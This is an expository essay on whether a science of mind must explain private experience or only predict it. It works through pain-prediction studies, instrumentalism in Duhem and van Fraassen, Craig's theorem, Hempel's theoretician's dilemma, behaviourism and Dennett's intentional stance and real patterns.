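# Instrumentalism and ontological reduction in the science of mind: must private experience be explained, or only predicted?

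## The question: what could a science of private experience deliver?

The science of mind studies mental states, such as pains, colour experiences and beliefs, but philosophers disagree about what it should aim to achieve. One possible aim is ontological reduction, which means showing that a mental state is nothing over and above something physical, as heat in a gas is just the motion of its molecules. Instrumentalists instead want concepts and models that predict what people do, report and feel, and they ask for no further account of what mental states are. The disagreement is sharpest over private experience, meaning what a mental state is like for the person in it, because nobody else has direct access to that.

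In a simple case, a person burns a hand, and a scanner records the person's brain activity while the hand still hurts. A computer model turns the recording into a number, 7. A doctor who has not seen that number asks the person to rate the pain from 0 to 10, and the person says 7.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) came fairly close to this in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. In four experiments, they applied heat to the forearms of 114 healthy volunteers and recorded their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of nerve-cell activity. The 20 people in the first experiment rated the heat on a nine-point scale. The researchers fitted a model to 19 of them, used it to predict the twentieth person's ratings, and repeated this until they had tested the model on everyone. The predictions missed by 0.96 points on average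 and had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ratings, where the maximum is 1. But the model used brain activity averaged over a dozen trials at each level of heat, so it predicted a person's typical rating rather than their rating at a single moment.

Pain at a single moment is harder to predict. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, gave 161 people brief laser pulses to the hand while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Once laser strength was controlled for, the brain responses accounted for only about 8 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in a person's ratings. This weak relationship appeared again four weeks later and in a separate group of 111 people. But the brain pattern that accounted for why some people gave higher ratings than others explained essentially none of those differences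 in the separate group. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, were more successful with fMRI data from 1,046 people, so the failure may be due to scalp recordings or group size more than to pain itself. Clinics make little use of this research so far. Fabregat-Cid, Escrivá-Matoses and De Andrés (2026), in *From Association to Prediction*, point out that many studies described as predictive never tested their model on outside patients.

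So the burned-hand case assumes a better model than anyone has. That assumption is acceptable, because the philosophical question is what would remain to be done even if the predictions were always correct.

A mental state is a condition of someone's mind, such as the person's pain or their belief that the stove is still on. The pain is also a private experience, because a bystander can see the blister and the wince but has to infer the hurt. A phenomenal property is a property that consists in what an experience is like, and the standard example is the hurtfulness of the pain. (The pain has other properties too, such as having started a minute ago.) A report is any public sign by which a person indicates an experience, such as the word "seven", a button press or a mark on a line, and anyone in the room can record it.

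### Four things a science might deliver

Someone who studies the burned hand might hope for any of the following.

1. *A prediction of the report.* The scan makes it possible to work out that the person will say 7.
2. *A prediction of the experience.* The scan makes it possible to work out how much the hand hurts.
3. *An explanation of why the experience occurs.* Someone can tell us why a burn like this hurts.
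4. *An account of what the pain is.* Someone can tell us what sort of thing the pain is, and whether it is anything more than activity in the brain.

The two predictions produce the same number, so they are easy to confuse. The doctor can test a prediction of the report by listening to the person, but nobody else can check a prediction of the experience directly, because other people know of the experience only through reports and other outward signs. The report can also be a poor measure of the experience. The person may overstate the pain to get a stronger drug, or may say 7 for a pain that a neighbour would call 4. Wager and colleagues partly addressed this difference in how people use the scale by comparing two scans of the same person and asking which went with more pain. Their method works within one person but doesn't show how one person's 7 compares with another's.

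Wager and colleagues describe self-report as "an imperfect measure of subjective experience", which presupposes that there is something beyond the report to measure. Yet they had only reports to fit their model to, and they concede that a weak signal from the model could not rule out pain in someone whose brain works unusually.

Reports are also only one kind of outward sign. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) describes an experiment in which existing brain signatures of pain failed to predict the faces people make when heat hurts them. The researchers had to build a separate signature, which had little or no overlap with the others. A model that predicts pain ratings correctly may therefore get facial expressions wrong, and it is not obvious whether the rating or the expression is the better guide to the pain itself.

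Someone who wants an explanation of why the burn hurts may be asking about causes, that is, what leads from hot metal to pain and what would interrupt it. In their fourth experiment, Wager and colleagues gave volunteers remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. As the estimated level of the drug in the brain rose, the pain signature weakened, by 53 per cent at the peak. Knowing they were getting the drug made no difference. Findings like this help to show where one can intervene. But the person may also be asking why any brain activity comes with a feeling at all, which philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness.

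Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by "explain". Mckilliam writes in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that philosophers of mind tie explanation to logical entailment and a satisfying feeling of understanding, while philosophers of science tend to settle for prediction and control. So two people could agree on every fact about the burned hand and still disagree about whether anyone had explained the pain.

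Explaining what pain is differs from predicting it. A cook with a thermometer can predict when water will boil without learning what heat is, which takes a theory such as the one that heat is molecular motion. One candidate account of pain is that it is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity. Another is that it is whatever state is caused by injuries and in turn causes wincing and complaint. A third is that it is not physical at all. Wager and colleagues found a neural correlate of pain (brain activity that reliably accompanies the experience), or something close to one. All three accounts are compatible with that finding, because two things can always occur together without being the same thing.

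How much of this list a person expects science to deliver depends partly on their view of two wider doctrines, physicalism and scientific realism. Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. If it is true, two people alike in every physical detail could not differ in whether their hands hurt. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true of things we cannot observe, such as protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides it into three commitments: the world science investigates does not depend on our minds, scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and the best scientific theories give us knowledge of it.

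Physicalism is about what exists and scientific realism is about how far to trust theories, so a person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks that feelings are non-physical, and that scientists could discover true laws linking them to brains, is a realist but not a physicalist. Someone else may be sure that everything is physical and still regard every current model of the brain as only a tool for making predictions.

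### Two kinds of instrumentalism

The American philosopher John Dewey coined the word "instrumentalism" for a broad attitude towards ideas in general. In the philosophy of science, according to the survey article *Instrumentalism*, it came to mean treating theories as tools for prediction and other practical ends rather than as accurate descriptions of nature.

Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, separates two claims that are often both called instrumentalism. The first is a claim about meaning, that theories are neither true nor false, which Sober rejects. The second is a claim about method, that predictive accuracy is the only thing that ultimately matters when scientists judge theories. Simplicity and the power to unify different findings count only so far as they help with prediction. A person can accept the second claim and still grant that every theory is either true or false.

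There is a similar split in the debate about minds. *Strict instrumentalism* is the view that a theory's posits, the things it assumes, are only tools for prediction, with no further truth about them to find. *Methodological instrumentalism* is the policy of seeking prediction and control while leaving open what the posits really are. This policy is a little looser than Sober's claim, because it is a decision about what to work on and doesn't require a theory of how scientists judge one another's results.

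Strict and methodological instrumentalists disagree about theories that make all the same predictions. Suppose one theory says the pain in the burned hand is a pattern of brain activity, and another says it is something additional that always accompanies the pattern. Both predict 7, and they agree about every other burn and every other patient. The strict instrumentalist holds that there is no fact about which theory is right. The methodological instrumentalist can say that there may well be such a fact, but that no prediction depends on it and a working scientist can do without it.

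Strict instrumentalists hold that once the predictions come out right, nothing about private experience is left to explain. Methodological instrumentalists hold that something may well be left, but that scientists may leave it aside, perhaps for philosophers and perhaps for good. The physicist Stoica (2020), in *Are mental states nonlocal?*, describes, without endorsing it, a position on which scientists need to give only an "instrumentalist reduction" of the mind to physics, not an "ontological" one. On this position, private experience "does not need to be explained" because nobody can verify it objectively. That could mean either that there is nothing to explain or that explaining it is not a scientist's job. The position as Stoica states it would also keep talk of minds out of scientific language altogether. Methodological instrumentalists have no reason to go that far, since they can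 go on talking about pain if doing so helps them predict what patients do.

Love (2026) takes a similar view in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*. Love thinks that researchers can study reports of experience and the brain activity that goes with them, but that no science can reach the experience itself, just as a survey can find out what people believe about the meaning of life but not what it is. In the case of pain, Love says, no biomarker (a measurable bodily sign) can prove or disprove that another person is suffering. In the laboratory, this view leads to much the same work as methodological instrumentalism. But Love says that science *cannot* explain private experience, whereas the methodological instrumentalist says only that scientists may decline to try. A successful explanation would therefore prove Love wrong, but would show only that the instrumentalist's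 policy had been cautious.

People sometimes mistake instrumentalism for one of three claims about what exists. Eliminativists hold that "pain" or "belief" names nothing, much as "phlogiston" turned out to name nothing. Illusionists hold that experience only seems to have phenomenal properties. Dualists hold that phenomenal properties are real but not physical.

A methodological instrumentalist could hold any of these views, or none, and run the same experiments, whereas a strict instrumentalist rejects the question these views are meant to answer. Stoica also lists illusionism and dualism separately from instrumentalism, but adds that instrumentalists and illusionists can be very hard to tell apart in practice.

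### Why beliefs and pains may need different answers

The person with the burned hand also believes that the stove is still on, and this belief is a different sort of state from the pain. It is about the stove, and it is true or false. The person can hold it while asleep or thinking of something else, and it need not feel like anything. It shows up mostly in conduct, as when the person reaches for the knob, warns a child or sends someone back to check. If an observer could predict all of this by treating the person as someone who believes that the stove is on, it would be hard to say what the observer had missed. The observer might still have missed something, such as a structure in the brain that stores the belief, but the person's own point of view does not obviously supply it.

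The pain seems different. An observer might predict the wince, the rating of 7 and the request for ice, and still appear to have left out the hurt, which is what the person wants to be rid of. Whether that appearance is correct is disputed, but it explains why someone might be a strict instrumentalist about beliefs and resist the same view of pains.

Philosophers have also divided the cases the other way. Paul and Patricia Churchland expect a mature brain science to drop beliefs, but they think it will show what sensations are. Daniel Dennett kept beliefs as something we attribute to people to make sense of what they do, but he denied that experiences have phenomenal properties as philosophers usually conceive them.

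Some mental states resemble both beliefs and pains. A person burned by a stove may become afraid of it. The fear is about something, as a belief is, and it also feels like something, as pain does. Someone who wants different answers for beliefs and pains will have to give one answer for what the fear is about and another for how it feels.

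## Instrumentalism about theories, and what changes when the theory is about minds

Instrumentalists first worked out their position for physics, where the disputed things are atoms and fields rather than pains. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic statement of it in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). "A physical theory is not an explanation", Duhem wrote. It is a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that should represent a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. By "explanation" Duhem meant stripping away appearances to see the reality behind them. To do that, a physicist would first have to settle what reality is made of, a question that metaphysicians had never agreed on and that Duhem left to them.

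But Duhem did not think that theories were arbitrary. *Duhem's Conception of Scientific Progress* (1992) quotes his conviction that physical theory is becoming "an increasingly natural classification", meaning that its ordering of the laws comes closer to nature's own. It is hard to see how someone who refuses to look behind appearances could know this. One answer, from *Motivational Realism*, is that scientific reasoning led Duhem to antirealism, while intuition motivated a kind of realism without justifying it.

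The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave instrumentalists a more exact position, called constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes the definition: "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate", and a person who accepts a theory need believe only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate, or in an older phrase "saves the phenomena", if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including events that nobody ever observes.

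Van Fraassen also has a stricter formulation, in which a theory is a family of models, and certain parts of each model stand for observable things. The theory is empirically adequate if the structures found in experiments and measurements match the observable parts of at least one model. Something is observable if humans could perceive it without instruments. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a person who travelled there would see them, but a paramecium is not, because someone at a microscope sees an image and has to infer the animal.

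Duhem and van Fraassen agree that a physicist can succeed without getting the unobservable world right, but they disagree about explanation. Duhem put explanation outside physics. Van Fraassen thinks scientists explain things all the time and can do so with false theories, as when they use Newton's theory of gravity to explain the tides. He takes an explanation to be an answer to someone's question that uses information from a theory, so a theory's power to explain is not further evidence that it is true. Van Fraassen also reads theories literally. He thinks the claim that there are electrons is true or false, but a person can accept the theory without deciding which.

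Neither Duhem nor van Fraassen is a strict instrumentalist, because both allow that there may be a further truth about what a theory posits. Duhem's advice to physicists is close to methodological instrumentalism. Van Fraassen's doctrine is about what counts as success in science as a whole, so a scientist can believe in electrons without violating it.

### Taking the word "pain" out of a theory

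A very small theory of pain shows how someone might do without a posit. It has two laws:

1. Anyone whose body is damaged is in pain.
2. Anyone in pain pulls away.

Suppose that an observer can see damage and can see people pull away, but cannot see pain. "Pain" is then a theoretical term, a word for something unobserved, and the other words are observational. The two laws together imply a third:

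3. Anyone whose body is damaged pulls away.

Law 3 does not contain the word "pain", yet it alone implies everything that laws 1 and 2 imply about what the observer can see. An observer who wanted only those predictions could discard laws 1 and 2.

The American logician William Craig proved in 1953 that something similar is possible for almost any theory that a logician can write down precisely. Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* gives the general result that any recursively enumerable theory is recursively axiomatizable. This means that if a computer could list all of a theory's consequences one by one, the theory also has a set of axioms that a computer could recognise. Recognising is harder than listing because it requires a test that always ends in a yes or a no. A sentence that has not yet appeared on the list may still appear later, so waiting may never settle whether it belongs.

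Craig labels sentences by repeating them. He takes the theory's consequences that contain no theoretical words, in the order in which the computer lists them. He writes the first one once, the second one twice with an "and" in between, the third one three times, and so on. A repeated sentence implies just what the single sentence does, so the new list has the same consequences as the old one, but the number of copies now shows each sentence's place on the list.

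For the toy theory, the list might begin with "anyone damaged pulls away" and then "anyone who does not pull away is not damaged". To test whether two joined copies of the second sentence form an axiom, someone can count the copies, run the computer until it produces its second sentence, and check whether that sentence matches the repeated one.

The stripped theory has exactly the same consequences about damage and pulling away as the original, but doesn't mention pain. It is useless in practice because it has infinitely many axioms, most of which restate one another. Craig conceded that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Ketland adds that people need the original theory to produce the stripped one.

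Van Fraassen might have welcomed the method, but he rejected it. He argued that deleting words from a theory leaves a "hobbled and hamstrung version" of its description of everything, rather than isolating what the theory implies about the observable world. Psillos writes in *Re-inflating Instrumentalism* (2022) that philosophers dismissed the instrumentalism based on Craig's theorem almost summarily in the 1960s, and that agnosticism like van Fraassen's was one of the positions that came after it.

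### The theoretician's dilemma

Craig's theorem seemed to support a complaint some psychologists were already making about their own theories. Clark Hull, who wrote equations for how rats learn, asked why anyone would use several equations where one would do. B. F. Skinner made the same point about causal chains. Depriving an animal of water makes it thirsty, and thirst makes it drink. If each step follows lawfully from the one before, drinking follows lawfully from deprivation, and a psychologist can leave thirst out.

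Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this complaint into an argument against theoretical terms in every science:

1. The terms and principles of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
3. If they do serve their purpose, they establish definite connections between observable things. But laws that mention only observable things could establish the same connections, so the terms and principles are still unnecessary.
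4. Therefore, the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Craig's theorem looks like a proof of the third. Hempel accepted the theorem but rejected the third premise because it assumes that a theory's only purpose is to let people deduce some observations from others. Scientists also want to make inductive inferences, whose conclusions are likely but not guaranteed, and they want theories that are economical and suggest new research.

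Hempel's example is a miniature theory of white phosphorus. Anything made of white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, burns the skin, and ignites at 30°C. Other substances can have some of these properties, and the theory contains no observable test that proves a sample is white phosphorus. So no observation follows deductively from any other, and Craig's method leaves only truths of logic. Yet a chemist who found the smell, the burns and the three kinds of solubility in one sample would sensibly conclude that it was white phosphorus and predict that it would catch fire in warm air.

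Adding a painkiller to the toy theory has the same effect. Suppose anyone in pain grimaces and complains, and anyone in pain who takes a certain drug stops complaining within an hour. The stripped theory now implies that anyone whose body is damaged pulls away, grimaces and complains, and that if they take the drug, they stop complaining within an hour.

Then a woman arrives with a migraine. She pulls away from the light, grimaces and complains, but her doctors find no damage after a thorough examination. A doctor with the full theory can reason that she has all the signs that pain leads to, so she is probably in pain and the drug will probably help. The stripped theory implies nothing about her, because its laws are all about damaged people. The examination matters because without it, a doctor with the stripped theory could have guessed at a hidden injury and reached the same prediction.

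Hempel's reply defeats the dilemma but falls short of what a realist would want. Once doctors have given the drug to enough people like this woman, they can leave pain out and write a new law that people with these three signs usually improve. The word "pain" helped them make the prediction before they had the data. An instrumentalist can agree that the word was indispensable for this and still regard it as only a tool.

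Hempel thought that saying a theory's posits exist is the same as saying the theory is true, and that scientists test both claims by checking what the theory implies about observable things. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later found his paper's whole picture of theories misleading, though the point about induction seems to hold without that picture.

### Behaviourists and their inner variables

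Hull and Skinner belonged to behaviourism, the movement that tried to make psychology a science of the observable behaviour of people and animals. Its founder, John B. Watson, wrote in 1913 that psychology's goal was to predict and control behaviour, and that introspection, a person's observation of their own mind, was not an essential part of its methods. Watson treated saying "it hurts" as behaviour to predict, like a rat's turn in a maze.

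Skinner kept Watson's goal but was willing to talk about private events. In Skinner's view, a toothache is a real event inside the body that differs from public events mainly because only one person can respond to it directly. Skinner argued that explanations of behaviour that stop at an inner state don't help anyone predict or control it, because a psychologist always has to go back to whatever produced the state.

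Skinner also had an account of how children learn words for pains that their parents cannot feel. The parent sees a swollen gum, or a hand held to the jaw, and supplies the word "toothache". Later the child uses the word when there is nothing to see. The parent can't correct those uses, so Skinner expected people to describe their pains less reliably than they describe tables and chairs.

Skinner also objected to psychoanalysis, arguing that Freud's concepts were superfluous and bad for research. Feigl and Scriven (1956) published his objection in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis*, alongside Scriven's reply that Skinner's approach violated its own methodological principles.

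Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl argued in 1948 that psychologists were using the same vocabulary for two kinds of inner variable. One kind, the *intervening variable*, is shorthand for a relation between things psychologists can measure. Hull's "habit strength", for example, is a number calculated mainly from how many times a reward has followed a response. If the formula predicts well, there is no further question of whether habit strength exists.

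A *hypothetical construct* is a supposed thing or process that nobody has observed. MacCorquodale and Meehl's examples include anxiety, a word some learning theorists used for an inner state that makes a rat avoid a place where it has received shocks. Someone who posits anxiety in this sense goes beyond the data, and the state may turn out not to exist.

"Pain" in the toy theory could be either. Suppose there are ten kinds of injury and ten kinds of response. A psychologist could write a hundred laws linking every injury to every response, or only twenty, with ten linking injuries to pain and ten linking pain to responses. If "pain" just means having one of the ten injuries, it is an intervening variable that shortens the theory, but it doesn't apply to the woman with the migraine, who has none of those injuries.

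The psychologist could instead define pain by the responses. The law about the drug would then cover the patient with a migraine, but it would amount only to the claim that people with these responses improve. A psychologist who had studied only burns would have little reason to believe that claim about migraines. A doctor who thinks that burns and migraines produce the same inner state, and that the drug acts on that state, has a reason to expect the drug to work for both. This reasoning treats pain as a hypothetical construct.

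Intervening variables are also hard to define. Edward Tolman and colleagues tried to define a rat's expectation of food at a certain place by a test: if the rat is hungry, has learned a path to the food, and finds that path blocked, it will run down whichever other path points straight at the food. Hempel repeats an objection from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so on Tolman's definition every rat that never takes the test expects food at that place. Carnap's solution was to apply the definition only to rats that take the test. The definition then leaves open what untested rats expect, so nobody can replace "expects" with a description of behaviour in every sentence where it occurs.

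Hempel also doubted that MacCorquodale and Meehl had found a difference in what the two kinds of term refer to. He argued that if a theory is true, all its terms refer to something, including any that psychologists have fully defined by observations. The two kinds still differ in what evidence could count against them. If researchers found no inner state that behaved like anxiety, they would have reason to give up the theory, whereas nothing they found in the brain would count against habit strength as long as the formula worked. *On behaviorism, theories, and hypothetical constructs* argues that many contemporary behavioural theorists still fail to distinguish adequately between realism, instrumentalism and pragmatism.

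Psychologists who posit a construct such as anxiety need some way to tell whether they are measuring it, but they have nothing like a standard metre to check a questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, treated this as an ordinary problem of supporting a theory by induction. The psychologist sets out the laws that are supposed to connect anxiety with other things, then sees whether the questionnaire scores rise and fall as those laws imply. Hempel thought a theory stripped of its theoretical terms could not use this kind of support.

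### Saving the reports or saving the experiences

The discussion so far has considered only observers who cannot see a pain, and who posit it much as they posit an electron. The person who has the pain does observe it, whereas nobody observes electrons, at least not in van Fraassen's sense. Someone with a burned hand does not posit a pain to explain their own wincing, and would know about the pain even if they managed to keep still.

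This affects how Craig's theorem applies. As Hempel pointed out, a logician can draw the line between theoretical and observational words anywhere, provided that the line is clear. If the doctor draws it, "pain" is theoretical, and law 3 can replace laws 1 and 2. But for the patient, "pain" is as observational as "damage", so there is no theoretical word to remove. Law 3 alone would leave out something the patient had observed.

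"Save the phenomena" can therefore mean two things when the theory is about minds. It can mean saving the reports, which requires a good theory to be right about what people say and do, or saving the experiences, which also requires it to be right about what they feel.

Two theories of a painkiller might both predict that people stop complaining when they take it. According to the first, the drug ends the pain. According to the second, the pain continues, but the drug blocks every outward sign of it and erases any memory of it. Someone who wants only to account for people's reports has no reason to prefer either theory, but if the experiences are also among the phenomena to be accounted for, at least one of the theories is wrong about the phenomena.

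Ordinary instrumentalism fits only the first aim. Hempel allowed that "observation" could be broad enough to include sensation and introspection. But Hempel added that empirical science aims at publicly testable statements, and the example from psychology was what a subject says or does under specified conditions. (Whether scientists should insist on public evidence is a separate question.)

Van Fraassen's account of observability does not settle whether pain is observable. On his account, a thing is observable, roughly, if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. Anyone who travelled to Jupiter could observe its moons, but no journey would let one person observe another's pain. So pain is observable if it is enough for one of us to observe it, but not if all of us must be able to.

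Critics asked van Fraassen why a cautious empiricist should believe in anything beyond their own sensations. He replied that unless we already understand experiences as part of the ordinary observable world, they are themselves theoretical entities and come from "an armchair psychology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from the philosopher Martin Kusch, that people can photograph a rainbow, so it is public even though it is not a physical object, but nobody can photograph a visual experience.

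These remarks suggest that private experiences belong with the posits. The remarks are more convincing about sense-data, the inner patches of colour that some philosophers thought we see whenever we look at something, than about pains. Someone looking at a tomato can easily doubt that there is also a red patch in their mind, but someone who has burned their hand will find it much harder to doubt that it hurts.

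Wilfrid Sellars gave a more general reason for treating experiences as posits in an essay in Feigl and Scriven's collection. He imagined people who could talk only about public things, until a genius called Jones proposed a theory that inner episodes cause what people say and do. Jones then taught the others to report their own inner episodes directly, without inferring them from their behaviour. In this story, people first posit inner episodes and later observe those same episodes because their training has changed.

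Sellars may well be right about how people acquire the concept of pain. A child has to learn the word. But it does not follow that the child's hand didn't hurt before learning it, or that the hurt was something a theory posited.

In physics, instrumentalists could say that they were sticking to what people observe and declining to speculate about the rest. An instrumentalist about minds has to choose whether a theory should predict only people's reports or their experiences too. A theory that predicts only the reports leaves out something the person reporting has observed. Including the experiences commits the instrumentalist to phenomena that only one person can check.

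### Does success show that the pain is real?

In a well-known argument against instrumentalism, Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". If there were nothing like electrons, it would be an amazing coincidence that theories of electrons work so well.

The toy theory gives a reason to be cautious about this argument. Its two original laws imply that people who touch a hot stove will pull their hands away, and people do. But the spinal cord starts to pull the hand back before the person feels any pain. The prediction is correct, without any miracle, even though the explanation behind it is false for at least that first quick movement.

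Van Fraassen replies to Putnam that theories compete as animals do. Those that predict badly are discarded, so we should expect the survivors to predict well, whether or not they are true. This explains why scientists tend to end up with successful theories, but not why a particular theory succeeds. Similarly, natural selection explains why there are so few slow antelopes, but not what makes a particular antelope fast.

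The realist has a better case with the painkiller. Assuming the drug worked, a doctor used a theory built around injuries to make a correct prediction about someone with no injury. It is reasonable to conclude that people with burns and people with migraines have something in common, and that the drug acts on it.

It is harder to say what people in pain have in common than to predict their behavior, because other theories would have led to the same prediction. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and a method Frank Ramsey invented in the 1920s can produce a rival theory by replacing "pain" throughout the original with "some property or other". According to the rewritten theory, injured people have some property that makes them pull away, grimace and complain, and that a drug removes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that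 the rewritten theory, called a Ramsey sentence, has exactly the same observable consequences as the original.

That property could be a brain state with no feeling. The theory's success is therefore evidence that people with burns and people with migraines share some inner state, but not that the state hurts.

Physicists lose little when someone rewrites their theories in this way. If something has the charge, mass and behaviour of an electron, few people would ask what more it needs to be one. Rewriting a theory of pain in this way leaves out the fact that pain hurts, which is what patients complain about.

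It can still be rational to believe in other people's pains when the evidence fits a rival claim equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns even constructive empiricists against arguing from underdetermination, citing the philosopher Gideon Rosen. All the evidence so far fits the claim that a theory is right about every observable event, but it fits equally well the claim that the theory is right only about events observed up to now. If equal fit made belief irrational, nobody could rationally expect the next person with a burned hand to wince. A doctor whose evidence fits "pain" and "some property or other" equally well is free to believe that the patient hurts or to suspend judgement.

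Patients' belief that they are in pain does not depend on the success of theories of pain, and they would still believe it if all those theories failed. The argument from success might have helped the doctor, who has to rely on inference, but it supports only the conclusion that a shared inner state exists, not that the state hurts.

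## Mental states as useful posits: beliefs, and perhaps experiences

When the person with the burned hand reaches for the stove knob, an onlooker will usually explain the movement by saying that the person believes the stove is still on. Nobody has identified that belief in anyone's brain, yet people constantly predict one another's behavior this way and are mostly right. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this success. On his theory, believing something is nothing more than behaving in a way that an observer could best predict by attributing that belief.

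### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. All three work on a chess computer, at least in principle.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* finds out what the computer consists of and what is acting on it, then calculates the next move from the laws of physics. This would work for anything, but for a computer the calculation is too long to be practical. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the computer will do what its makers designed it to do. With a copy of the program, they can work out the next move line by line without knowing the physics of the hardware. The prediction may fail if the computer overheats, because it may then stop working as designed.

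Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the chess computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, whether or not it involves acting on purpose.) They might reason that the computer wants to win and knows it would lose a rook by taking the knight, so it will leave the knight alone. This prediction takes a few seconds and no knowledge of the program, but it is riskier because the program may play badly. Even when the intentional stance doesn't single out one move, it can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

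The method is the same with people. The observer attributes to a person the beliefs and desires they ought to have, and then expects them to act sensibly. The beliefs are mostly truths that matter to the person and that they have had a chance to learn, and the desires are for things like food, comfort and the absence of pain. The person at the stove has seen the flame and doesn't want another burn, so they will turn the knob.

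Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer. He excludes lecterns, which this criterion seems to let in, because attributing beliefs to them gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already expected it to stay put.

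The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps we are believers only to observers less clever than they are. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone, the Martians can predict each movement of the broker's fingers, but they would not know that countless other movements, or the same order from a different broker, would have had much the same effect on the market.

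In another of his examples, a woman answers the phone, hears that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the route, and would be baffled by the eavesdropper's success.

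### When is a pattern real?

The reply to Nozick assumes that a pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) explains how, using six small printed images. A program printed each image as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, to make five black squares like a crude bar code. It also added random noise, and the images differ only in how much. In one, the bars are almost perfect. In two others, a quarter of the printing is noise, but the bars are still visible. The last is so noisy that nobody could see any bars.

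Dennett tests for a pattern by asking how much information it takes to send an exact copy of the image. The crudest method, sending the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). If a shorter message would do, the image contains a pattern; otherwise the dots are random, by a definition he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

A shorter message can describe the cleanest image: "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots." Picking out one dot from 900 takes ten bits, so listing nine exceptions takes 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send every dot. But the most efficient code for errors that common needs only about 730 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars, so the bars still count as a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, knowing about the bars saves no bits.

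A pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, even if nobody has found it. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, people would probably see no pattern in the string, but it could be compressed just as much.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how patterns can give rise to a vocabulary. The game runs on a grid of squares, each on or off, that all change together by one rule. At each step, a square stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, becomes or remains on if exactly three are, and otherwise becomes or remains off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every later state of the grid exactly.

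But people who watch the game soon start talking about gliders and eaters instead of squares. A glider is a group of five lit squares that reappears one place along the diagonal after four steps. An eater can destroy a glider and then recover its own shape. No square ever moves, yet "the glider will reach the eater" is a good prediction, and making it is much quicker than applying the rule to every square. The prediction can be wrong, because debris may break up the glider on the way.

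In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters. Dennett repeats an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about ten trillion squares, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who knew how to read the pattern could ignore the squares and predict White's next move by working out the best one. The rule governing the squares doesn't mention chess, but the observer would usually be right and would avoid an enormous amount of calculation.

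Two people can also find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each bet.

Jones and Brown might also have rival accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts predict her well and they mostly agree, but sometimes they conflict, perhaps over whether she will order steak or lobster, or even over whether she will take her own life. Whoever is wrong treats the error as noise, and over the years neither predicts better than the other. Dennett holds that there may then be no fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such accounts to Fahrenheit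 and Celsius, but correct readings on those two scales never conflict. Some accounts are still plainly wrong, such as one that can be defended only by claiming that Ella mistook bullets for chocolates in foil.

### Why Dennett regretted the word "instrumentalism"

In the 1970s, Dennett was willing to call his theory instrumentalist. He later regarded the word as a tactical mistake, since he had always thought of himself as some kind of realist. The word suggests that beliefs are convenient fictions. It also encourages the idea that whether someone has beliefs depends on the observer, and Dennett admits that his presentation sometimes invited that reading. He replies that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

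Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but it is useful for describing real forces. People can define such points at will, and some are useless. Dennett's example is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them, although some people have by selling them.

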